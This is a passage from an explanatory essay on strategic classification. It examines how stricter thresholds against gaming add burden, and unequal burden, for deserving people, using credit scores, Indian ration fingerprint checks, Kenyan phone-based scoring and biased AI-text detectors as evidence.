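A higher threshold never lowers A's burden, so it never lowers the gap. In the two-group example, each unit of score has a cost of 2.5 for A and 5 for B, so k is 2 and the gap equals A's burden.

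| Threshold | Unqualified A members accepted | Qualified B members rejected | Burden on A | Burden on B | Social gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The first row shows that counting mistakes can miss unequal burdens. At 0.7 every qualified applicant gets in, so the rule satisfies a fairness criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which requires the same acceptance rate among the qualified members of each group. Yet qualified members of B have to spend twice as much. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal acceptance rates among qualified people do not guarantee a small gap in burden.

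Perfect accuracy would not guarantee equal burdens either. If the institution could set a threshold of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, it would make no mistakes, but the burden would be 0.40 on A and 0.20 on B. The gap would now be reversed, because A's members would have to do more to show that they qualify.

### The social gap when scores differ

A gap between groups can also arise when gaming is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues call group B "disadvantaged in features" relative to group A when B's qualified members tend to look less promising. More exactly, for any likelihood of being qualified between 0 and 1, a larger share of B's qualified members than of A's falls at or below it.

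This can happen even if the two groups contain equally many qualified people. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, so errors are a sign of a weak candidate. But non-native speakers also make errors for reasons unrelated to care, so a careful non-native speaker looks less promising than an equally careful native speaker. It can also happen because qualified people are more common in one group than in the other. If the features include a stand-in for group membership, such as a postcode, the prediction will partly reflect the group's average. In the group with the lower average, this reduces the likelihood assigned to qualified members as well as unqualified ones.

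To see why the gap grows, suppose that 30% of A's qualified members and 50% of B's are below the current threshold, and that each unit of likelihood costs α. If the threshold goes up a little, everyone below it has to pay for the extra distance and nobody comfortably above it pays anything. The average burden rises at a rate of 0.3α for A and 0.5α for B. Since B always has the larger share of its qualified members below the threshold, every further increase widens the gap. Adding up these increases from 0 to a threshold t gives

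social gap = α ∫ [F_B(l) − F_A(l)] dl, from l = 0 to t,

where F_A(l) and F_B(l) are the shares of each group's qualified members with a likelihood of l or less. In a chart, this is α times the area between the two curves up to the threshold.

The theorem does not require costs to be linear. It requires that starting slightly higher saves a person at least as much when the threshold is high as when it is low. A nearly flat fee would violate this condition. If anyone could pass any threshold for about the same sum, the gap would be roughly that sum times the difference between the two groups' shares below the threshold. The gap would shrink towards zero as the threshold rose past nearly everyone in both groups.

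In both theorems, B already bears at least as much burden as A at the naive threshold, and hardening adds to that disadvantage.

### How much depends on the measure

Whether a stricter rule always widens the gap depends on what counts as a loss. Take one member of A and one of B from the earlier example, both qualified and with a true score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the member of A faces a burden of 0.5 and the member of B faces a burden of 1. Their burdens rise to 0.75 and 1.5 with a threshold of 0.9, and to 1 and 2 with a threshold of 1. The difference in burden therefore grows from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1.

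But acceptance is worth only 1, so the B member would never accept a loss of 1.5 or 2 to get it. Once the threshold passes 0.8, this person gives up and loses the place, which is a loss of 1 however high the threshold goes. The A member's loss keeps rising until it is also 1, so the difference between their actual losses shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to zero.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge this. If they measure the utility of qualified people instead of burden, B still never does better than A, but the gap need not grow with the threshold. In the two-group example as a whole, the gap still grows over the range the institution would consider, from 0.10 at a threshold of 0.7 to 0.20 at 0.9. This is much less than the rise from 0.10 to 0.40 in the table. The finding that a common threshold is harder on B is therefore more robust than the finding that each increase in the threshold widens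 the gap.

### American credit scores

Milli and colleagues illustrate both kinds of gap with a sample of 301,536 credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A borrower counts as having defaulted after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on at least one account during the next 18 to 24 months, and otherwise as having repaid. They say lenders typically required a score of 58 for prime rates.

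Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. At every point on the scale, the share of Black repayers with that score or lower was at least as large as the share of white repayers. The likelihood of repayment rose steadily with the score, so Milli and colleagues could use the score in its place. They assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount and calculated the social gap for thresholds from 0 to 100. The gap rose with the threshold, and it rose faster when they made points more expensive. When they assumed that each point costs Black borrowers more than white borrowers, the gap rose faster still.

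Milli and colleagues used real scores and repayment records, but they assumed the costs of gaming. They did not measure what it costs anyone to raise a score, or whether the borrowers tried. Given the difference in scores and an assumed fixed cost per point, their theorem guaranteed that the gap would not fall. Their calculation shows how large the gap would be at different costs, but not which cost is right. They had a reasonable argument, though no measurements, for expecting Black borrowers to face higher costs. People can reduce their debts by earning more, and the wage gap makes that harder for Black borrowers.

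The Federal Reserve collected the data for its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). According to the report, the Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 people in June 2003. About 20% of them had neither of the two scores on file, mostly because they had too few active accounts, so the number of scored borrowers must be smaller. The scores came from a model by the credit bureau TransUnion, although Milli and colleagues call them FICO scores.

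The threshold of 58 is also uncertain. A score of 620 becomes 58 if the usual scale of 300 to 850 is converted linearly to a scale of 0 to 100. But Avery and colleagues, who worked with the same records, describe the Federal Reserve's rescaled scores as percentile ranks, and on their own percentile scale they put the upper limit of "subprime" at about 24. If the scores in the credit study are also percentiles, 58 is a much stricter threshold than 620. The direction of the result is the same either way, since the gap grows across the whole scale.

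### What newer credit data add

The difference in scores among people who repay also appears in a much larger dataset. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among people with no serious delinquency in the four years after they were scored, Black people's scores averaged 71 points lower than white people's. People whose parents were in the poorest fifth had scores about 76 points lower than those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

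The size of the difference depends heavily on who counts as deserving. When Bakker and colleagues looked only at people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, the difference between Black and white people fell to about 13 points.

In the same data, 61% of Black people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people of the same age and score. By this test, the scores are too generous to Black borrowers as a group, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings can be true because, when two groups repay at different rates, only a score that predicts repayment perfectly can give equal marks to equally reliable people and also mean the same thing for everyone who has it.

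This second finding also makes it hard to explain the credit gap mainly by gaming. In the data, white borrowers are more reliable than Black borrowers with the same score. If the main difference between the groups were that white borrowers padded their scores more, as members of A do in the model of Hu and colleagues, white borrowers would be the less reliable group at a given score. White borrowers may still find gaming easier, but if so, other differences outweigh the effect.

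One such advantage is the good credit history that people can inherit for free by becoming authorised users of a parent's card. Customers of "piggybacking" firms pay for the same benefit. In the records that Avery and colleagues studied, only 19.9% of Black people had an authorised-user account, compared with over a third of people overall. In a revised version of their paper, Bakker and colleagues (2026) estimate that differences in these accounts explain at most about 12% of the gap between Black and white people's credit scores, and that late payments and delinquencies explain a further 65%.

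Avery and colleagues also simulated adding an old, spotless account with a high credit limit to everyone's file. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on their percentile scale, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. The share of borrowers who would move up a credit category differed only slightly between demographic groups. A Black borrower and a white borrower who paid a firm the same fee to be added to such an account would therefore get roughly similar results. Unequal access seems to depend more on whether borrowers have relatives with good accounts than on the price of being added to a stranger's.

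In the simulation, the same purchase can be worth 22 points to one person and almost nothing to another, which also casts doubt on a fixed price per point.

### Ability to game and ability at the task

So far, gaming ability has been unrelated to merit. In the two-group example, A and B contain equally many qualified people, but A's members are better at raising their scores. A defender of strict rules could object that people who are better at gaming are often also more qualified. Perhaps Ben finds preparation hard because he learns slowly, in which case his result under the rule reflects something relevant about him.

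Economists have developed this idea in signalling theory, which Hu and colleagues discuss as related to their own work. A qualification that takes effort or money to obtain can identify good workers if they can obtain it more easily than others. Gaming can sort people in the same way. Suppose that group membership no longer matters, but people who merit acceptance can add 0.4 to their scores and everyone else can add only 0.2. Any threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 then sorts everybody correctly. The rule turns no qualified people away, though they still have to spend something to get in, and they spend least at 0.7.

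Now suppose the reverse, so that qualified people can add 0.2 and unqualified people can add 0.4. This could happen if the unqualified have had more practice at gaming or have fewer scruples about it. A threshold of 0.9 would reject 40% of the qualified people, and a threshold of 0.7 would accept 40% of the unqualified. Any threshold in between would make both kinds of mistake. Strictness therefore works well when merit makes gaming easier, but not when it makes gaming harder.

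Whether gaming favours the deserving depends on what it requires. A strong student may well pick up exam technique quickly. Gaming credit scores also favours the deserving to some extent. In the simulation by Avery and colleagues, adding an account through piggybacking would lift more than a quarter of all subprime borrowers into the next category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies.

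In many other cases, gaming takes money, time or information. Milli and colleagues mention social media accounts whose owners buy followers, which shows wealth rather than influence. They also cite research on high-achieving students from low-income families, many of whom never apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them. These students know less about how admissions work, but they are already high achievers, so their difficulty with the system is not a sign that they would do badly at college.

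A third example is the "tenure clock", the period in which academics must earn a permanent post. Many universities let new parents of either sex stop it for a year. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which this policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested reason is that women still did more of the childcare, which left men more time for research during the extra year. The men's additional research was real work and not gaming, but they could produce more that year because of their circumstances, not their talent.

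The two abilities are easy to confuse in the credit case. Milli and colleagues argue that Black borrowers find it harder to raise their scores because lower wages make it harder to pay down debt. But someone who earns more and pays off debts has become a safer borrower, so this is improvement, not gaming. Difficulty in earning more could also make a person less likely to repay, in which case difficulty in raising one's score would be some evidence about merit. This link seems to be weak, at least for differences between groups. Bakker and colleagues find that income explains only about 15% of the gap in repayment between Black and white people.

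Where gaming ability does not reflect merit, the same decision indicates different levels of merit in different people. With a threshold of 0.8 in the two-group example, the accepted members of A have an average true score of 0.7 and those of B have an average of 0.8, because members of B had to be better to get in. If an institution followed up the people it accepted and found that one group regularly outperformed the other, that would be some evidence that the threshold was harder on that group. Not finding this pattern would be much weaker evidence that the threshold was equally hard on both groups, because other differences between them can hide or reverse it, as the credit data show.

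Comparing only groups can also hide unfairness within them. Ben would still lose his place even if most members of his group could game easily. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that any fixed threshold violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In the example, two members of B with true scores of 0.69 and 0.70 are almost equally good, but only the second can get in when the threshold is 0.9.

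The inference from a low score to low ability is weakest of all for people like Cora, who could game cheaply but refuse to.

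## Measured cases: welfare identity checks, phone-based scoring and detectors of AI-written text

Milli and colleagues used real credit scores but had to assume how hard it is to raise one, so their case study could not test how much a strict rule burdens people. Testing that requires data on people who live under such a rule: what they spend to meet it, how many deserving people it turns away, and who those people are. Researchers have collected some of this data for food rations in India, a phone-based score in Kenya and software that looks for AI-written text. In each case, part of the harm may come from a crude instrument rather than from strictness, and a designer can improve a crude instrument without letting more gaming through.

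### Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system sells subsidised food through local ration shops. Some of the food never reaches the intended households because people along the way divert it and record sales that did not happen, a loss economists call leakage. To reduce leakage, the eastern state of Jharkhand began asking customers for a fingerprint, which a device in the shop checked against Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system. The check worked only for households that had linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

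Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the fingerprint requirement with a large randomised experiment. Randomly chosen areas got the requirement first, and the areas still waiting served as a comparison. The 2020 working-paper version, which covered areas with 15 million beneficiaries, found that the requirement did not reduce leakage by itself. It slightly raised the cost of collecting rations and cut benefits by 10% for people who had not linked an ID.

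The extra burden here brought no gain in accuracy, although in the theory a stricter rule brings the institution at least some. A likely reason is that a fingerprint proves the customer was in the shop, but not that the shopkeeper handed over the full ration. Someone entitled to 5 kilos of rice who gets 4 leaves the same fingerprint as someone who gets all 5.

The state later began using the devices' records for reconciliation. It worked out how much grain each shop should still have in stock and reduced the next delivery by that amount. Leakage then fell a lot, but so did the amount households received. A shop that had already sold its supposed stock on the side now had too little grain for its customers. The evidence for this stage is weaker because it comes from comparing periods before and after the change, not from random assignment.

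Muralidharan and colleagues report that, over the reforms as a whole, corruption fell and 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point, though not necessarily for good.

Researchers dispute how to interpret these results. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze et al. call Muralidharan and colleagues' summary of their own findings misleading. They stand by a diagnosis of "pain without gain" and think the short-lived reconciliation episode does little to change it. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their interpretation. The diagnosis fits the randomised result well, but it is harder to say how much the fingerprints contributed to the later fall in leakage. Reconciliation needs a record of every sale, but it may not need a fingerprint for each one. If ordinary electronic records would have been enough, the fingerprints added a burden with little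 benefit.

The predictions about cost, wrongful rejection and unequal burden all hold here to some degree. Costs rose only slightly for most people, and the lost benefits were concentrated among those who had not linked an ID. Their position resembles Ben's, since they deserved their rations but found the new requirement harder to meet. But linking an ID doesn't indicate whether a household is entitled to food, so this part of the harm came mostly from the crudeness of the test.

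The harm from reconciliation did come from strictness, but towards shopkeepers. In the models described so far, the people who face the stricter rule are the ones who might game it. In Jharkhand, shopkeepers did the gaming, and their customers received too little when the state tightened its rule.

### A phone-based score in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere offer small "digital credit" loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. People game these scores. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day.

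Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app of this kind and tested it on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. For example, they might offer someone up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". The correct payment depended on the person's actual income, which the researchers knew from a survey.

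To design a rule that accounted for gaming, the researchers first had to find out how easily people could change each behaviour. They recorded how people used their phones without any incentive. Then they paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text sent, and measured how much that behaviour changed. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to a given incentive as the number of people called during working hours.

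In the model, changing a behaviour by d units costs ½cd², where c is the measured cost for that behaviour, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the rule pays β for each unit, a person keeps going until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at d = β/c. The standard rule uses the weights that best predict income when nobody is gaming, while the robust rule uses the weights that predict it best after everyone has changed their behaviour by β/c.

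The table gives the two rules for income, in US cents. The last two columns show β/c, calculated from the published weights and costs.

| Behaviour in a week | Cost c | Standard weight | Robust weight | Predicted change, standard | Predicted change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |
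| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule puts a large penalty on texting. People can easily text less, so the robust rule cuts that penalty by almost three quarters. It leaves the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, nearly unchanged.

When Björkegren and colleagues showed people the exact rule, the robust version's typical error across all the characteristics they tried to predict was $4.13, 11% lower than the standard version's $4.64. For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Revealing the rule reduced accuracy by 23% for the standard version and 9.3% for the robust one.

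These gains are probably larger than a typical application would see. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain in the online appendix that they chose the characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They note that this tends to select cases more sensitive to gaming.

### Whether the Kenyan users were worse off

The experiment recorded payments to users but did not measure their welfare. Payments averaged $3.54 a week under the transparent robust rules, about 11% less than the $3.96 under the transparent standard ones. Some of the difference may be money users would have got by gaming, and losing that is not an injustice. But the averages do not separate people who had been overpaid from people who deserved more than they got.

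The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much effort users put into gaming. Under the standard rule for income, the changes in the table would mean effort and inconvenience worth about 2.7 cents a week for an average user, compared with about 0.6 cents under the robust rule. Both amounts are tiny next to a payment of over $3, but the robust rule, which is more accurate, leads to less than a quarter as much gaming.

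The robust rule does not seem to underpay people who refuse to game, either. If someone like Cora makes 40 calls, sends 30 texts and receives 30 in a week, with 10 of those texts in the evening, the standard rule would pay her about $3.16 and the robust rule about $3.22, including the constant that each rule adds to everyone's payment.

The robust rule avoids the trade-off between accuracy and burden because it changes the weights instead of raising a threshold. The experiment provides little evidence about wrongful rejection because payments rose smoothly with the score, so nobody was accepted or rejected.

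The burden was low partly by luck, because the rule that Björkegren and colleagues tested aimed only at accuracy, and gaming hurts accuracy only when some people do more of it than others. They point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), that if everybody games equally well, all scores shift by the same amount and the predictions stay as good as before, even though the gaming may burden people heavily. The designer can then subtract the shift from everyone's payment. Suppose all users sent 11.3 fewer texts to gain 4.5 cents each. Lowering every payment by 4.5 cents would restore accuracy, and only people like Cora would end up underpaid.

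The 2020 version also proposes a remedy: adding users' gaming costs to the quantity the designer tries to minimise, weighted as the designer sees fit. A government might do this, but a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to, since a rule can serve the firm well even if everyone wastes effort gaming it.

The experiment also measured how much the difficulty of gaming varies between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only about 9%, and most of the variation had no identified cause. So the difficulty does vary between people, as Hu and colleagues assumed, but the data do not show the same kind of difference between rich and poor.

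Most institutions will have to guess these costs, and people guess them badly. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The guesses were generally too low, which would lead a designer to expect too much gaming and make a rule more resistant to it than necessary. But for outgoing texts the guess was about 100 times too high. A rule for income built on the guesses would still have captured around four fifths of the predicted improvement, but one for intelligence would have been no better than the standard rule.

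The largest source of error in Kenya was that phone use predicted income poorly, explaining less than 3% of its variation. Even in weeks when nobody had a reason to game the standard rules, their typical error was $3.66, about as much as the average payment. When the app paid someone too little, the cause was much more likely to be weak prediction than the hardening of the rules against gaming.

### False accusations by detectors of AI-written text

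AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools use them to catch students who hand in a model's work as their own. The mistake that harms honest students is flagging an essay they wrote themselves. Detector researchers call this a false positive, because a positive result means the text was classified as AI-written. It is a false negative for a rule that decides whether to accept an essay, so "false accusation" is a clearer name.

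Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on essays written by people. Liang (2025) gives the full figures in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. The detectors were almost always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders. They did much worse on 91 practice essays from a Chinese education forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, they flagged 61% of these as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the 91, and at least one flagged 89.

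The 18 essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word. Language models tend to write predictable text, but so do people with a small vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them. This fits the explanation that simple vocabulary leads to flags, though these flags were not purely false accusations, because ChatGPT had edited the essays.

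The detectors misjudged non-native speakers because their prose was plain and predictable. The employer in Milli and colleagues' example, who counts grammatical errors, also misjudges non-native speakers, but for their mistakes.

One weakness of the comparison is that the two sets of essays differed in more than their writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) makes the general point that high detector scores for non-native writing may reflect the subject, the conventions of a discipline or a writer's habits rather than proficiency, and proposes comparing versions of the same document. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, responded with its own finding that its product showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.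 It also mentions anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' style for AI.

Newer evaluations suggest the problem persists, although detectors now vary widely. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, summarises several of these evaluations. Stowe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors and found that essays by learners of English were still more likely to be labelled machine-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday genres. The openly available detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI text. When the researchers capped false accusations at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still catch AI text.

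That last result helps to distinguish the effect of a strict cut-off from the effect of a crude detector. A school can make false accusations rarer by moving a detector's cut-off, but it will then miss more AI text. Most of the detectors in the audit would catch almost no AI text if a school accepted no more than 5 false accusations per 1,000 honest essays, because their scores for human and AI text overlap too much for any cut-off to work. The one exception shows that a detector can keep false accusations low and still be useful, at least for the kinds of text in the audit.

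A detector can meet a strict overall limit on false accusations and still wrongly accuse one group far more often than another. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 honest essays are by native speakers and 100 are by learners of English. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the first group and 4.1% of the second, it makes 5 false accusations in total and meets the 0.5% limit, but a learner is 41 times as likely to be accused as a native speaker. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) likewise found that a single cut-off produced very different rates of false accusation across encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The paper did not test non-native writing, but it concludes that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and test.

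A student accused of submitting AI-written text has little evidence to dispute, because a detector returns only a verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source. Appealing to a human reader may or may not help. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites one study in which five people who used language models every day made a single error on 300 English articles, and another in which participants in a Japanese web survey recognised human writing as human only 31.5% of the time. *How Short Is Too Short?* recommends against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

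The detector results are strong evidence that detectors wrongly reject honest writers, and some groups more often than others, but they do not show that hardening caused either problem. Liang and colleagues tested existing detectors without modifying them, and the most likely cause of the false accusations was that the detectors relied on predictable wording. To measure the effect of hardening, researchers would have to tune a detector against evasion and count false accusations among the same honest writers before and after. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison. False accusations could fall if the tuning gave the detector better evidence of where a text came from, but not if it only widened the range of text that counts as suspicious.

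## Subsidies, secrecy and other ways to lower the burden

If a rule is hardest on people who find gaming expensive, the institution could subsidize them. A college might pay for poorer applicants' test preparation, for example. Hu and colleagues prove that such a subsidy can leave some applicants worse off, including recipients, and none better off, because the institution may raise its threshold at the same time.

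### How a subsidy can backfire

Suppose that in the 50-to-60 example, the institution pays half of everyone's gaming costs. A point now costs Ada 0.05 instead of 0.1, and people with ordinary costs can afford to add 20 points instead of 10. To keep out those with true scores below 50, the institution has to raise the threshold from 60 to 70. Ada, whose true score is 55, now has to add 15 points and pays 0.75, up from 0.5. People who refuse to game get nothing from the subsidy, and those among them with true scores from 60 to 69 lose their places.

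Ada pays more because of how the institution chooses its threshold. Whatever a point costs, someone who only just merits acceptance must spend all that acceptance is worth to reach the threshold. Ada starts 5 points above that person, so she spends the price of 5 points less. Halving the price halves that saving, and a higher price would increase it. If each point cost 0.2, the threshold would be 55, which Ada already meets, so she would pay nothing.

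In the main example of Hu and colleagues, only the disadvantaged group, B, receives the subsidy. Groups A and B are the same size, and true scores in each are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of A deserve acceptance if their true score is at least 0.4, and members of B if theirs is at least 0.3. Raising a score costs members of B more than members of A, and in both groups each further increase of the same size costs less than the one before.

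Without a subsidy, the institution chooses a threshold of about 0.398, which classifies every member of B correctly but lets in some unqualified members of A. This misclassifies 6.4% of all applicants, while a threshold of 0.546, which classifies every member of A correctly, would misclassify 6.5%. If the institution can subsidize B, its best plan is to pay about 44% of B's costs and raise the threshold to 0.546, because fewer qualified members of B will fall short of it with the subsidy.

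The table compares this plan with a subsidy that leaves the threshold unchanged. The last column and the individual costs follow from the published cost curves.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy and higher threshold | Subsidy, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 | 0.398 |
| Share of A wrongly accepted | 12.8% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Share of B wrongly accepted | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Share of B wrongly rejected | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
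| Cost to a B member with a true score of 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Cost to a B member with a true score of 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

The subsidy makes it cheaper for members of B to raise their scores by any given amount, but it also makes a higher threshold more attractive to the institution. In this example, the higher threshold adds more to their costs than the subsidy saves. A member of B with a true score of 0.45 used to get in without doing anything and now pays 0.46 even with the subsidy. Members of A have to reach the higher threshold without a subsidy.

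Hu and colleagues show that B can lose even if the institution considers wrongful rejections twice as bad as wrongful acceptances. The harm in that example is tiny because the best subsidy covers only 0.6% of B's costs. They also prove a slightly weaker result for flat subsidies, which cover each person's costs up to a fixed amount. Some individuals may gain from these, but both groups lose on average. These results show that subsidies can do harm, but they don't show that subsidies usually do.

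An institution can avoid the harm by committing to judge people as it did before the subsidy, as Hu and colleagues recommend. If the threshold stays at 0.398, no applicant is worse off and many members of B pay less. However, the subsidy also lets some unqualified members of B reach the threshold, so the institution misclassifies 9.8% of all applicants instead of 6.4%. Because the institution would be paying for a subsidy that makes it less accurate, it needs a reason other than accuracy to keep its commitment.

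### A world without gaming

If cheaper gaming can hurt applicants, they might be better off if nobody could game. Hu and colleagues prove that both groups and the institution sometimes prefer this. Their Proposition 5 compares three situations: nobody can game, people game, and people game while B gets a subsidy.

The proof uses an example in which each unit of score costs members of A 3 and members of B 4. Members of A again qualify at 0.4 and above, and members of B at 0.3 and above. Without a subsidy, the institution aims to make the same number of mistakes about each group.

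If gaming is impossible, the institution sets the threshold at 0.35 and misclassifies 5% of applicants. If gaming is possible, it sets the threshold at 0.64 and misclassifies about 9%. With a subsidy that covers about a fifth of group B's costs, it raises the threshold to 0.733 and misclassifies about 6%. If we count a place as worth 1 and subtract what people spend, the average member of group A gets 0.65 without gaming, 0.53 with it and 0.43 under the subsidy. For group B the figures are 0.65, 0.49 and 0.42.

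These are averages, and some individuals still prefer that gaming be possible. Members of A with true scores between about 0.31 and 0.35 get in only because they can game. Every member of B does at least as well when no one can game.

In the 50-to-60 example, the hardened rule gives people with ordinary costs the same decisions they would get if nobody gamed, so their effort on gaming is wasted. When costs differ between groups, gaming also causes mistakes that the institution cannot remove by moving the threshold. Proposition 5 is therefore a reason to look for measurements that are hard to fake before paying to help more people fake the current ones, though it gives no method for finding them.

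### Making burden part of the designer's goal

An institution that has to live with gaming can still ask for less than the Stackelberg threshold. To decide how much less, a designer can add burden to the quantity that the rule is supposed to minimise:

mistakes + weight × social burden

In the worked example with evenly spread likelihoods, raising the threshold t increases accuracy at a rate of 1.5 − 2t and burden at a rate of 4t². At the Stackelberg threshold of 0.75, accuracy stops increasing, but burden is still rising at a rate of 2.25. Any positive weight on burden therefore moves the best threshold below 0.75. If one unit of burden counts as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy, the best threshold is about 0.60.

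The penalty is most useful when a rule uses several features, because it can then also change which ones count. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's credit-card test, a small weight on the penalty cut the burden with almost no loss of accuracy. But a designer can't determine the right weight from data, because it reflects how much the institution is willing to give up for the people it judges.

Penalizing average burden may still leave one group with most of it. A designer could instead cap the difference in burden between groups, as Keswani and Celis (2022) propose in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*. They show that a more familiar fairness requirement, accepting the same share of each group, does not cap this difference.

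The reason is that a group's burden is the product of two numbers:

burden = share of the group rejected × average cost for those rejected to get in

Equal acceptance rates equalize the share of each group that is rejected, but not how far the rejected members fall short. Suppose an institution rejects half of each group before anyone games, and raising a score by one point costs 1. If the rejected members of A are 10 points short on average and those of B are 20 points short, the burden averaged over each whole group is 5 for A and 10 for B.

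Keswani and Celis tested this on credit scores from 1 to 100, trying every pairing of a threshold for Black borrowers with one for white borrowers. Among pairings that accepted the two groups at nearly the same rate, the gap in burden ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them. Many of these pairings would make no sense to a lender, so the range shows what is possible under equal rates rather than what is typical. With their cap on the gap, the best rule was 86% accurate, compared with 88% without it.

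They also used census data on about 251,000 people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000, assuming that the same change in features cost Black people twice as much as white people. Here burden is the average cost for everyone in a group, qualified or not.

| Rule | Black acceptance rate minus white | Gap in burden |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | −11 points | 2.23 |
| Equal acceptance rates | +1 point | 1.12 |
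| Cap on the gap in burden | +24 points | 0.04 |

The capped rule was 82% accurate, compared with 84% for the unrestricted rule. To bring the groups' burdens closer together, the capped rule had to accept Black people at a much higher rate than white people. That result follows largely from the assumed costs, which Keswani and Celis did not measure. The capped rule also requires separate thresholds for each group, which many institutions cannot use. Under a single threshold, the gap in burden usually grows as the threshold rises, so capping the gap usually means lowering the threshold.

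### Protecting the worst-off group

An institution can close the gap in burden between groups by making things harder for the group that had it easier, so a small gap is not always good. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* argues for looking at the group with the heaviest burden instead. The paper is about algorithmic recourse, the practice of telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted.

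Researchers often call recourse fair if rejected people in each group face the same average cost. Suppose two groups have 2,000 people each, with 100 rejected in the first and 1,000 in the second, and every rejected person must spend 10 to be accepted. Recourse is fair by that standard, but the average cost across all members, accepted or rejected, is 0.5 in the first group and 5 in the second. The standard also does not account for whether the rejected people were qualified, and any who were are paying to correct the institution's mistake.

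The paper's training method starts with an ordinary classifier and finds the qualified people the classifier rejects. It then calculates how large a burden each of them would bear to be accepted, gives the most heavily burdened people more weight, and retrains the classifier. After several rounds, the classifier makes fewer of the mistakes that are burdensome to correct. The method doesn't use race or gender, so an institution can apply it without collecting that information.

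On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, the method reduced the burden on the worst-off racial group from 1.28 to 0.79 with one way of generating recourse and from 4.56 to 3.01 with another. Accuracy rose from 81% to 82% in both cases. In the second case, every group's burden fell but the gap between racial groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85, so a designer who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original classifier.

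The paper also tested an existing method that aims to accept the same share of qualified people in every group. When the groups were men and women, the rates were equal, but both rounded to 0%. This shows why it is risky to judge a rule only by the gap between groups, though such a poor result is weak evidence of how well a more careful version of the method would perform.

These results do not show that the method would work against gaming, because the experiments treat everyone's features as fixed when they measure accuracy. The classifier becomes more lenient towards people who look somewhat unpromising, and the acceptance rate for the least-accepted racial group rises from 6% to about 15%. If unqualified people responded to the new rule, some of them would also find it easier to get accepted. The paper suggests studying recourse as a Stackelberg game in future work.

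### Drawing the threshold at random

A rule that treats groups equally can still treat two nearly identical people very differently if only one of them can reach the threshold. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proposes choosing the threshold at random, so that the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the true score.

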